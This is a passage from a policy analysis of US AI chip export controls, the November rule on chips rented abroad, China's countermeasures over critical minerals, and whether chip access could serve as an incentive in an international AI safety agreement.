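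Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, countries that joined would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Outsiders would get no AI chips or chip-making equipment, and might face sanctions. This would probably persuade most countries to join, since few can make advanced chips, but it would not persuade a country that already had enough of them.

### Chip export controls after 16 November

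Access to chips is an incentive only if a country can gain it by cooperating. The United States currently denies China its best chips regardless of what China does about AI safety. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump wants to sell China only "older chips" and has suggested that Nvidia's Blackwell chips could follow in two or three years, once better ones exist.

The US rule of 16 November on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad closed a gap in these controls. It applies to data centres in any country, and those already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that most shipments of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need a licence too, and that countries that tolerate evasion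 could face import restrictions. A week later the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting chips, and six other Southeast Asian firms on its trade blacklist.

The effect could be large. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected China to rent nearly a third of its advanced computing power abroad by the end of 2027 and to get another 7% from smuggled chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that strict enforcement and an end to sales of Nvidia's H200 to China would together double America's advantage over China in computing power in 2027, from 6 times to 12 times. By 2030 the advantage could be from 5 to 17 times, depending mostly on how many chips China makes itself.

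Beijing sees the rule as a broken promise. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept supplying critical minerals. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November but has not yet taken any. A week after the threat, it extended the suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but only until 27 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The wider trade truce expires on 10 January. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that Beijing is waiting to see how Washington enforces the rule.

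A country that gets no American chips has none to lose by cheating, so strict controls on chip exports remove a possible penalty. Chinese analysts in Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* also expect that a long halt in Nvidia's shipments would speed up the switch to Chinese chips, which Washington can't cut off. Supporters of strict controls argue that the United States can safely slow its own AI development only if China slows down too, and that controls can slow China without its consent. They may be right about the next year or two.

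The United States could instead license a limited number of chips for monitored use in China, in return for inspections, and stop renewing the licences if China cheated. China would want a promise that Washington wouldn't also stop renewing them in a dispute over tariffs or Taiwan, though it has more reason to doubt such a promise after 16 November.
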